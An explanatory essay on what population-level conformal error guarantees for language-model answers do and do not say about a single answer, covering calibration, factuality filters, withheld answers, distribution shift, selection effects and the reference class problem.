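# What a population-level error guarantee tells a user deciding about one answer

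## How an AI answer comes to carry an error guarantee

An error guarantee is a proven upper limit on how often a procedure's outputs are wrong, under stated assumptions. Statisticians have worked with such limits since the 1940s, and researchers have recently extended them to the free-text answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of this work relies on conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to set a cut-off so that new outputs are wrong at most a chosen share of the time. Much of the method's appeal is that it does not require knowing how the model works inside.

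Users generally encounter an error guarantee as a label on an answer. For example, a medical question service might print "at least 90% of our answers contain no false claim" under every answer. Suppose a user asks whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a particular blood-pressure tablet and gets a three-sentence answer. The label describes all the answers the service gives to everyone, but the user must decide whether to take the painkiller based on this one. How much the label can help depends on exactly what the operator has proved, which depends on how the operator arrived at the 90% figure.

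### Setting a cut-off from past cases

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction. It splits the data into two parts, one for building the model and one, the calibration set, only for measuring it. The calibration set consists of n past cases with known answers.

The operator first chooses a score, a number that increases as the model's output agrees less with the truth. For a program that labels photographs, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the probability the program gave the correct label. The operator computes this score for each of the n calibration cases and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where a is the error rate the operator will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With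 1,000 calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the cut-off is the 901st smallest score. For a new photograph, the procedure returns every label whose score would be at or below the cut-off. This list, called a prediction set, contains the right label at least 90% of the time.

A small example shows how the proof works. With nine calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 20%, the cut-off is the eighth smallest calibration score, since 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the nine cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It lies above the cut-off only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 2 in 10 chance. In general, with n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate a, the new score stays at or below the cut-off with probability ⌈(n + 1)(1 −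 a)⌉/(n + 1), which is never less than 1 − a. The "+1" counts the new case. This argument assumes that no two scores are equal, but the guarantee also holds when there are ties.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even with an extremely poor model and a small calibration set, and that exchangeability is the one property it fundamentally requires. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, so a random sample of past questions is enough, provided that the new question comes from the same source. A bad model or a bad score makes the prediction sets less useful. If the scores are random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the prediction sets are random collections of labels, large enough to contain the correct label at the required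 rate but otherwise useless.

A calibration set can be too small for the desired error rate. With fewer than 99 cases, the position in the ranking that the formula gives for a 1% error rate lies beyond the end of the list, so the output must exclude nothing to keep the guarantee. The operator must also fix the error rate before looking at the results. An operator who calibrates for a 5% error rate, finds the outputs too vague and switches to 20% has used the data to choose the rate, so the ordinary proof no longer applies. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla explain this problem in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) and construct a more demanding guarantee that holds for all error rates at once, which lets operators choose a rate after seeing the results.

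### From a cut-off to a filtered answer

A list of candidate labels works well for photographs but poorly for free text, because an open question has no limit on its possible answers and a list of everything that might be right would be unreadable. Error guarantees for free-text answers are largely based on a method that Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They observed that a vaguer statement is compatible with more possible facts. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true for every possible birthplace in the state, while "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" is true for only one town. Making an answer vaguer therefore corresponds to enlarging a prediction set, and the simplest way to do this is to delete parts of the answer.

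The procedure is called a conformal factuality filter. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims. A scoring method then gives each claim a number meant to rise with the chance that the claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto's best-performing method has the model answer the question five more times and counts how many of the new answers repeat the claim. The filter then deletes every claim that scores at or below a cut-off and merges the rest into readable text.

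The cut-off comes from the calibration set, in which someone has marked every claim as true or false. Each calibration answer receives a single score for the ranking. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the highest score of any false claim in the answer. Suppose an answer about a medicine contains four claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the claims at 0.80 and 0.30 are false. The answer's score is 0.80, because that is the lowest cut-off that removes both false claims. It also removes the true claim at 0.60, because the scoring method ranked that claim below a false one. The rank argument then applies unchanged. The filter removes every false claim from a new answer whenever the highest-scoring false claim is at or below the cut-off, which for exchangeable questions happens with probability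 at least 1 − a.

Under this guarantee, an answer counts as correct only if every remaining claim is true, so one false claim among twelve makes the whole answer an error. An answer from which the filter has deleted every claim still counts as correct. The proof assumes that the merging step neither adds nor drops a claim, although a language model often does the merging. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of surviving claims next to the merged text so that they can compare the two.

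Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections: requests for short biographies, real search queries and competition mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid crowd-workers. The biographies were the hardest case, with only 25 to 30% free of false claims before filtering. Filtering raised that figure to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. In one example, GPT-4 had described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a political activist and historian, a member of the National Liberal Party and an opponent of Soviet policies. Filtering left the claims that Ralli-Arbore was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, born in 1848, who died in 1933. On the search queries and the mathematics problems, filtering raised the share of answers free of false claims by about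 15 percentage points and removed roughly a quarter and a tenth of the claims, respectively.

Those accuracy figures come from an older model, but stricter filtering still removes more content. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, studied a later version of the filter for step-by-step reasoning, which also deletes any step whose premises have been removed. With hand-made scores and an error limit below 10%, that filter had to remove up to 60% of the true claims. When they trained the scoring method to keep as much as possible, it retained up to 141% more true claims on mathematics problems under the same guarantee. Some systems that look up documents before answering now also use the same basic sequence of splitting, scoring, cutting and merging, as in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026).

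A "90%" given without explanation could refer to several other kinds of guarantee. Some systems return several candidate answers, at least one of which is correct at the stated rate, as in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026). Others limit the average share of false claims in an answer, so an answer with one false claim in ten counts less against the limit than an answer with five. Some systems decline to answer when their confidence is low, and the error limit applies to the answers they do give. The method of Kuwahara and colleagues limits how often a summary leaves out an important sentence, but it does not guarantee that the summary is more accurate than its source.

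### What the probability averages over

The guarantee on the medical service's answers is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all questions of the tested kind, not for each question or type of question. "Marginal" is a technical term for a probability averaged over everything left unspecified, and doesn't mean the guarantee is slight. In conformal prediction, the average is over both the new question and the draw of the calibration set.

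The marginal guarantee is an average over possible new questions, so errors can cluster in some of them. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A procedure that is always right for group A and always wrong for group B succeeds exactly 90% of the time, so the marginal guarantee holds, even though a member of group B would have good reason to ignore its answers.

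A conditional guarantee rules this out because it holds within a named group of questions or, at the limit, for each single question. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives both a marginal and a group theorem for the same false-claim filter. The marginal theorem uses one cut-off for all cases, while the group theorem uses a separate cut-off for each group, computed from that group's calibration cases. A guarantee for every single question cannot be obtained without further assumptions. Marginal and conditional guarantees may have the same number, so a user who sees only the number cannot tell which kind it is.

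### The luck of the calibration set

The second average, over the calibration set, is less familiar and matters to anyone who uses one particular service. Suppose that a hundred operators adopt the same model and scoring method, and that each collects its own random sample of past questions from the same source. Their samples differ, so their cut-offs differ, and so do their true success rates, meaning the share of outputs that would be correct over an unlimited run of new questions. The marginal guarantee is that the expected success rate is at least 90%. An individual operator's rate can still be below 90%, and its users don't benefit from the higher rates of other operators.

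How far individual operators stray is known exactly, provided that the cases are independent draws from one source (a somewhat stronger condition than exchangeability) and that no two scores are equal. The derivation starts by replacing each calibration score with the share of all possible cases that score no higher. Whatever the original scores looked like, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cut-off is one particular score in the ranking, so the true success rate behaves like the number in the same position among n random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In the notation of Angelopoulos and Bates,

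true success rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)a⌋,

and the brackets now mean rounding down.

For 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, l is 100 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 90.0% and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is about 1 percentage point. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) reports that about 96% of this distribution lies between 88% and 92%. For 100 cases, the distribution is Beta(91, 10), with a standard deviation of about 3 points. According to Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, around 46% of systems calibrated on 100 cases have a true success rate below 90%, and around 10% have one below 86%.

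A larger calibration set hardly changes the share of operators whose success rate falls below 90%. Even with 1,000 cases, nearly half do, because the method aims at 90% and the results scatter on both sides. However, a larger set reduces how far they fall short. Mohri and Hashimoto saw this scatter in their own experiment. They randomly split each set of 50 questions in half, calibrated on one half, measured on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average success rate followed the target closely, but single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of that variation comes from measuring on only 25 answers, and some comes from calibrating on only 25.

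The remedy is a guarantee with two numbers, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 10% of outputs are wrong". The 10% is a limit on the true error rate of the calibrated system in use. The 95% is the chance that a random draw of calibration cases produces a system that meets that limit. Any given system either meets the limit or doesn't, so the 95% describes the calibration method and not the answer on the screen. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces the idea, which is much older than conformal prediction, to the "tolerance regions" that the statistician Samuel Wilks introduced in 1941, and shows how to convert an ordinary conformal guarantee into a two-number guarantee and back.

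To obtain the second number, the operator moves the cut-off further up the ranking. With 1,000 cases, the ordinary rule leaves 99 calibration scores above the cut-off. For a guarantee of "at most 10% wrong, with 95% confidence", only 84 can lie above it, according to Hulsman's tables. With 100 cases, the number drops from 9 under the ordinary rule to 4 under the stricter one. The table below compares the two rules. The average error rates in its last row are calculated from the cut-off's position in the ranking.

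| | 100 calibration cases | 1,000 calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off under the ordinary 10% rule | 91st smallest score | 901st smallest score |
| Typical scatter of the true success rate | about 3 points | about 1 point |
| Error limit that the ordinary cut-off supports with 95% confidence | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Cut-off for "at most 10% wrong, with 95% confidence" | 96th smallest score | 916th smallest score |
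| Average error rate under that stricter cut-off | about 5% | about 8.5% |

With 100 cases, an operator must run the system at about half the permitted error rate to be reasonably sure of staying within the limit. A filter does this by deleting more claims. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend the two-number form for small calibration sets. They accept that it gives more cautious outputs and suggest relaxing either number if the outputs become uninformative. With large calibration sets, the two rules converge.

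The confidence requirement can also raise the stated limit. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters the claims that models make about images and limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. It calibrates on 400 prompts and aims for a limit of 10% with 90% confidence. But its procedure searches up to 20,000 candidate cut-offs, any of which could do well on those prompts by chance, so the limit that holds for all of them together is 17%.

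The operator of the medical question service calibrated a conformal factuality filter on 1,000 past questions under the ordinary 10% rule, then ran the finished filter on 1,000 fresh test questions from the same source. Reviewers found a false claim in 100 of the 1,000 outputs, which just meets the 10% limit. The theorem does not require such a test, but a test can reveal that an assumption has failed, and it gives the operator a direct estimate of this particular filter's error rate. The standard exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 8.2% to 12.0%. The label "at least 90% of our answers contain no false claim" is therefore fair as a marginal guarantee. To add "with 95% confidence", the operator would have to recalibrate at the 916th score, which would delete more of the text users now see. The answer about the painkiller came from the same filter but was not among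 the 1,000 test outputs, and no reviewer has checked it.

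## Checking what was counted and which questions were tested

The 90% on the painkiller answer's label depends on how the operator counted errors and where the test questions came from. An auditor can usually find both in the operator's documentation, and a user can ask for them. The definition of an error comes first, because every later figure depends on it.

### What counts as an error

The medical service's 10% limit applies to whole answers. Another service might report the share of false claims across all its answers, which is usually much lower. Suppose the medical service's 1,000 test answers contained 2,400 claims, and each of the 100 wrong answers contained exactly one false claim. Then 10% of the answers are wrong, but only 4.2% of the claims are false.

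The gap is also large in practice. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer 60 real search queries using Wikipedia passages. Before any filtering, 86% of its claims had support, but only 65% of its answers consisted entirely of supported claims. A user who will act on a whole answer needs the answer-level figure, while the claim-level figure is closer to what someone needs when looking for a single fact in a long answer.

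"Supported" and "true" are also different standards. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), a language model compared each claim with a reference answer and the retrieved passages, then marked it as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counted as a success. A true claim can therefore count as an error if the passages don't mention it, and a false one can count as a success if it repeats a mistake in a passage. Similarly, if the medical service's reviewers worked from last year's edition of a drug reference book, they would pass an answer that contradicts a warning published this spring.

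Some claims have no clear label under any standard. In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply their filter to an answer to the question "What is Visual Studio Code?" The filter deletes the description of this Microsoft program as "open-source", which they count as false. Microsoft publishes most of the program's source code under an open licence but distributes the finished program under a proprietary one, so a reviewer could defend either label.

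None of these definitions counts an omission as an error. If the filter deletes a true sentence about kidney disease from the painkiller answer, the remaining sentences can still all be true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* proposes a separate measure, "sufficient correctness", the share of outputs that contain enough correct information to answer the question. A second version is limited to questions for which the unfiltered answer had enough information, so it measures only the losses caused by the filter.

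The last thing to check is who applies the definition. That study used a language model, gpt-5-nano, to label claims, and compared its labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. This is reasonable evidence that the model labels about as consistently as a person. But the students disagreed on 27% of the claims, which is a lot when the error limit is 10%. In both of Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the answers also judged them, so it may have overlooked its own typical mistakes.

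The theorem limits errors as the labels define them, so labelling mistakes affect what it guarantees about actual errors. Suppose the medical service's reviewers miss one in five of the answers that contain a false claim and never flag an answer that doesn't. If they found 100 wrong answers, there were actually 125, and the error rate over all outputs is 12.5% rather than 10%.

### Withheld answers and the step from 10% to 16.7%

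An auditor should next check how many of the 1,000 test outputs contained any text. In 400 cases the filter had deleted every claim, and the user would have seen only a notice that no reliable answer was available. These withheld answers count as correct, so all 100 errors are among the 600 visible answers, which gives an error rate of 16.7% (95% confidence interval about 14% to 20%).

The user with the painkiller question can see an answer. For that user, the 16.7% figure is a better starting point than the 10% figure because it leaves out the 400 withheld outputs.

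Rehman and Yeh express the relationship as a formula. In words, the success rate over all outputs is the share withheld, plus the share visible times the success rate among visible answers. For the medical service, this is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.833 = 0.90. Rearranged for errors, it becomes

error rate among visible answers = error rate over all outputs ÷ share of outputs that are visible.

The guarantee limits only the error rate over all outputs. If a filter withheld 90% of its outputs, every visible answer could contain a false claim and a 10% limit would still hold.

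The table shows this for Rehman and Yeh's two sets of experiments. The questions came from Natural Questions, which contains search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPT-6 Luna's output determined whether it searched again, while the other two models followed a fixed search procedure.

| Model and questions | Target success rate | Outputs with any text left | Of these, answers with every claim supported |
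|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multi-article questions, one search | 90% | 61.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, search queries | 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, search queries | 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, search queries | no filter | 100% | 65.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, search queries | 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, search queries | 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

The first row resembles the medical service. Over all outputs, the filter came within a fraction of a point of its 90% target, but about 15% of the visible answers contained an unsupported claim. The GPT-4o-mini rows are more worrying because raising the target from 80% to 95% hardly changed the quality of the visible answers. The filter met the stricter target almost entirely by withholding more answers. By the official count, 96.4% of outputs were fully supported at the 95% target. With GPT-6 Luna, the visible answers did improve,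 from 65% fully supported without a filter to 89% at the strictest setting, but at that setting five in six questions received no answer.

These percentages are rough. Each configuration used only 60 questions, which Rehman and Yeh repeatedly split into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. At the 95% target, a typical GPT-4o-mini test therefore had about three visible answers. The averages over 100 splits also do not fit the formula exactly, because the number of visible answers varies from split to split.

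The same pattern appears in larger tests. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* covers biographies of 601 people, 1,050 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 search queries, using open models from four families. It reports two figures that together reveal withheld answers. The "non-empty rate" is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim, and "non-vacuous empirical factuality" is the share of those outputs in which every claim is factual. At high targets, the filters returned so many empty outputs that low usefulness is among the study's main findings. The researchers had given the model enough reference material to answer each question, so an empty output was a system failure rather than a sensible refusal.

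If an operator publishes the non-empty rate next to the guarantee, users can do the division above. Without that rate, they cannot tell whether a 10% limit allows up to 11% or up to 50% of non-empty answers to be wrong.

### Whether the tested questions resemble the user's

Even a correctly computed 16.7% describes only the questions in the test. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, brought a case against Workado over an accuracy figure the company had applied to a different kind of text than the one tested. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate.

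According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built the underlying model or tested it on writing like its customers'. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published separate test results for academic and non-academic text. Workado took its 98.3% from the academic results. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the best accuracy the students reported was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado also advertised the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which the students had used in training.

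Workado settled, so no court has tested these allegations. The settlement bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. The 98.3% was a test result with no theorem behind it, but a proved guarantee would have failed in the same way, because the customers' texts came from a different source than the tested ones.

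The case also shows why a reader needs to know first what counts as an error. In a press statement, the FTC gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly identified. Its overall accuracy, which also counts the human-written texts it correctly identified, is 74.5%. A student worried about a false accusation would need a third figure, the share of human-written texts that the tool wrongly flags.

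Test sets often cover less than their names suggest. In both of their studies, Rehman and Yeh selected questions with a known answer and usable evidence in Wikipedia. That is sensible for an experiment, but the results do not cover questions Wikipedia cannot answer. If the medical service chose its test questions similarly, its label would not cover a question about a drug too new for the reference book.

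A test that matched users' questions at first can also go out of date. Hu and colleagues calibrated the standard filter to a 90% target, then gradually or abruptly changed the mix of test questions over 2,000 steps. The success rate fell to between 81% and 83% on a set of medical questions, depending on the pattern of change, and to about 88% on biographies. They also calibrated the filter on the earlier half of a set of prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot, and tested it on the later half. The share of each topic changed over time, and the filter's success rate was below the target most of the time.

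Their repair gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble recent ones. It needs no new labels, because it compares only the questions and answers. On the medical questions, it brought the success rate back to between 89% and 90%, but the share of claims kept after filtering fell from about 91% to about 72%. With the real prompts, the method took about 150 steps to come near the target. It assumes that only the mix of cases changes, while the chance that a given answer to a given question is correct stays the same. This assumption fails if, for example, a new safety warning makes an old answer false.

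A change of model raises a similar problem. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* calibrated filters on a small set of claims written by GPT-4, then applied them to the output of small open models. Success rates could fall below the target, especially at strict targets and on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods met the target with one model, though they deleted many more true claims, and then missed it with another. The paper concludes that filters must be calibrated with the same answering model and scoring method that users will get. Most updates change a model less than a switch from GPT-4 to a small open model does, and an update may well improve the answers, but a label computed for the old version gives no guarantee for the new one.

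The same researchers also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Success rates dropped sharply as the share rose. When they added such false claims to the calibration set, in at least the same proportion as in the test, the filter met its target again but withheld many more answers. An operator would have to guess that proportion in advance. With 25% in the test and only 10% in the calibration set, the success rate stayed far below the target. The experiment is a harsh test because it adds errors by design, and its results apply more to deliberate manipulation than to everyday use.

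The most dependable repair is to label some recent cases. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, take a small labelled sample from the new population. They use part of it to train a second model that predicts when the original model will be wrong, and the rest to set the cut-off. The guarantee then holds for the new population whatever has changed, as long as the population does not change again. Their method chooses among fixed labels, so it would need adapting for free-text answers. But an operator of a factuality filter can follow the same principle and recalibrate on a fresh sample of users' questions.

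### When the user or the system selects the cases

A hospital pharmacist who uses the medical service might answer routine questions from memory and consult it only when stuck. Suppose this pharmacist could have answered 400 of the 600 test questions with visible answers without help. The service made 20 errors on those 400 questions and 80 on the other 200.

| Questions with a visible answer | Number | Errors | Error rate |
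|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist could answer unaided | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| The pharmacist would be stuck | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 600 | 100 | 16.7% |

The label is as accurate as before, but the pharmacist faces an error rate of 40%. The calculation assumes that questions that are hard for the pharmacist are also hard for the AI. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the error rate on the pharmacist's questions is also 16.7%, and if the AI does best on the questions the pharmacist finds hardest, the rate is lower still. The operator's test can't show which case holds, because the operator doesn't know when the pharmacist gets stuck. A record of whether past answers to the pharmacist's own questions were correct would help.

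People also select answers after seeing them. For example, a patient may act on an answer only if it says that a combination of drugs is safe. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data that shows how much such selection can change an error rate. The method had a nominal error rate of 1% over all compounds. But among compounds whose prediction set contained only the label "active", the ones a chemist would pursue, more than 30% of the sets were wrong.

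Both figures can be right. With 10,000 compounds, a 1% limit allows 100 errors. If the method marks only 300 compounds as "active" and nearly all the errors are among them, about a third of those 300 are wrong. Dividing the error limit over all cases by the share selected gives the highest error rate the limit allows among the selected cases. The same calculation applies when a filter withholds answers, because the filter selects which answers to give.

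The statistical fix is a selection-conditional guarantee, which limits the error rate among the cases that a given rule selects. The ordinary proof fails for these cases because the calibration set contains many cases that the rule would not have selected, so the new case is no longer interchangeable with them. Jin and Ren's method swaps each calibration case with the new case and runs the selection rule again. If the rule selects the calibration case in the new case's position, that calibration case joins a "reference set". The method then computes the cut-off from the reference set alone.

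Suppose a service sends doctors only the 50 outputs with the highest confidence each day. The reference set is then the calibration cases whose confidence exceeds that day's threshold. The guarantee holds for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases, provided the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable before selection.

The method sets the cut-off using only the calibration cases that the rule would select, which can leave little data. If the rule would select 5% of 1,000 cases, about 50 remain. With fewer than nine, a filter with a 10% limit would have to delete everything. The operator must also know the selection rule and be able to run it on the calibration cases. This is possible for "the 50 most confident outputs" but not for "whenever a pharmacist is stuck". In the pharmacist's case, the operator would do better to collect and label a sample of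 questions that pharmacists have sent.

Some methods limit the "false coverage rate", the expected share of selected cases that are wrong, and count this share as zero when they select nothing. Jin and Ren point out that with a single new case, any method with an ordinary marginal guarantee already meets this limit, so the limit gives a user with one answer no extra protection.

A factuality filter can also withhold an answer by removing everything in it, and the guarantee may count that empty answer as correct. Adding a second, stricter cut-off, calibrated only on similar answers that survived the first filter, would not solve this problem if empty answers still counted as correct. The second filter would empty some of the surviving answers, so the new guarantee would still not limit errors among the answers that users finally see. To limit those errors, the operator has to define success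 so that an empty output does not count, or decide which questions to answer before the final calibration and then show every one of those answers.

### A short checklist

1. Does one false claim make a whole answer wrong, or does the figure count individual claims?
2. What source did the reviewers check claims against, how recent was it, and were the reviewers people or a model?
3. What share of outputs did the system withhold? If withheld answers count as correct, divide the error rate by the share that was visible.
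4. Where did the test questions come from, and which kinds did the operator leave out?
5. When did the operator last calibrate the system, and has the model or the scoring method changed since then?
6. Does the user bring the same mix of questions as in the test, or only the difficult ones?
7. Did the user or the system pick out this answer because of what it says?

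## Whether a group's error rate applies to one of its members

Most people would take the 16.7% error rate among visible answers as the chance that the painkiller answer contains a false claim. With the label's original figure, they would reason that 10% of such answers are wrong and this is such an answer, so it has a 10% chance of being wrong.

Philosophers call the step from a frequency in a group to a probability for one member direct inference. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* uses the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas and nothing else about Flint is relevant, the probability that Flint has fleas is 5%. Insurers price policies and doctors estimate risks this way. The step is not a valid deduction, though, because both premises can be true while the conclusion is unreasonable. Someone who has just watched Flint scratch for ten minutes still knows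 that 5% of dogs have fleas and that Flint is a dog, but should no longer put the probability at 5%.

### Neyman's objection

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who built the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, would have rejected applying a group's error rate to one of its members. A confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the unknown quantity in a fixed share of repeated samples, say 95%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes Neyman on whether the true value has a 95% probability of lying between the two limits once they have been calculated from a sample. He wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative." The true value is a constant that either lies between the limits or doesn't, so the probability can only be one or zero. The Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* explains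 that a procedure can have a probability of this kind but a specific interval cannot. By the same reasoning, the painkiller answer either contains a false claim or doesn't, and the operator's 10% describes the filter.

Neyman still thought intervals were useful. In 1941 he wrote that statisticians should "behave as if we actually knew" that the true value was inside the interval, and that this decision had nothing to do with belief. This approach makes sense for anyone who follows one policy many times. A hospital that acted on all 600 visible answers would have acted on 100 wrong ones, whatever its staff believed about any single answer.

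A user with one answer is in a harder position. They can swallow the tablet, look for the leaflet or ring a pharmacist, and the sensible choice depends on how seriously to take the possibility that the answer is wrong. They can hardly avoid giving that possibility some weight, because every choice does so. Someone who takes the tablet at once, for example, acts as if an error is unlikely. So the user needs a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence, that the answer is wrong.

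The group's rate is the obvious candidate if the user knows only that this is one of the visible answers. The user has no reason to think it safer than a typical visible answer and settle on 5%, or to think it worse and settle on 40%. Any other number would also fail to match the totals. If all 600 people with visible answers had settled on 5%, they would have expected 30 wrong answers in total but received 100. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, and Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, disagree about much else, but both accept that a person who knows nothing beyond the group's rate should adopt it. Neyman could perhaps have accepted this too, and objected only to calling the result a probability.

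### Many groups, many rates

A user rarely meets the condition of knowing nothing else about the answer. The painkiller answer belongs to several groups: all the service's answers, its visible answers, its answers about drug combinations and its answers given on a Tuesday. Error rates may differ across these groups, and direct inference then gives a different chance of error depending on which group the user chooses. John Venn discussed this difficulty in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach gave it its standard formulation in 1949 as the problem of the reference class, the group whose rate a person applies to a particular case.

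Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn restates this advice as two principles. Let R be a group of answers, T the set of wrong answers, c the answer the user is deciding about, and freq(T | R) the share of answers in R that are wrong.

1. If freq(T | R) = u and c belongs to R, there is a defeasible reason to take u as the probability that c is wrong. "Defeasible" means that the reason holds until further information overturns it.
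2. That reason fails if c also belongs to a narrower group R′ inside R, and freq(T | R′) differs from u.

An auditor who replaces the label's 10% error rate with 16.7% is following the second principle. R is the full set of 1,000 test outputs, R′ is the 600 with visible text, and the auditor uses the rate for R′ instead of the rate for R.

The word "reliable" matters because the narrowest group that contains the painkiller answer is the answer alone, whose error rate is either 0% or 100%. If narrower groups always took precedence, this unknown rate would defeat every direct inference. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher of probability, proposed stating each rate as a range. Under his rule, a narrower group replaces a broader one only if its range does not contain the broader group's range. The range for the answer alone is 0% to 100%, which contains every other range, so the answer alone never replaces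 a broader group. Thorn argues that Kyburg's condition still allows some inferences that should be rejected, but keeps the idea that a vague statistic for a narrow group should not replace an informative one for a broad group.

Artificial groups cause a separate problem. If the painkiller answer is grouped with the 100 wrong answers from the test, at least 100 of the 101 members are wrong, so direct inference from this group gives the painkiller answer about a 99% chance of being wrong. Nobody should accept that figure, because the other 100 answers were chosen for being wrong. Kyburg noticed the problem in 1961. Later theories mostly restricted direct inference to groups whose members share some natural property, and Thorn complains that they left "natural" largely unexplained.

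The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects everyone, not only frequentists, who define probability as a rate in a group. He split it in two. The metaphysical version concerns whether a single event has one true probability. Hájek answered that probability always relates an event to some condition. The chance of error given that an answer is visible and the chance of error given that it concerns a rare disease can therefore differ and both be correct, just as a person can be at different distances from Paris and Rome. The epistemological version concerns which of these conditional probabilities should guide a person's beliefs and choices, and Hájek conceded that it remains unsolved.

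Treating probability as personal opinion doesn't remove the problem of choosing a group either. As Devanesan summarises the argument, a subjective theory may require only that a person's opinions be consistent. Someone could then be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they are 1% sure that it won't, so the theory doesn't help anyone make a decision. If it also requires opinions to follow the evidence, it needs a way to choose among the statistics for different groups. Theories that define probability as a physical tendency need to specify which conditions produce the tendency, and theories that define it as how strongly evidence supports a claim need to specify the evidence.

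### A conflict between two groups

Suppose another user of the medical service has acute porphyria, a rare inherited disease in which some common drugs can trigger an attack. The user asks about a painkiller and gets a visible answer that cites a clinical guideline. The operator's 600 visible test answers break down as follows.

| Visible answers | Number | Wrong | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
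|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 100 | 16.7% | 14% to 20% |
| About a rare disease | 20 | 8 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| Citing a clinical guideline | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 71% |

Answers about rare diseases are worse than average and answers that cite guidelines are better, and neither group contains the other. Their overlap is narrower than both, but it contains only three answers, which are too few to rely on. Reichenbach advised forming no judgement in such a case. This protects the user from an unfounded belief, but the user still has to decide about the tablet.

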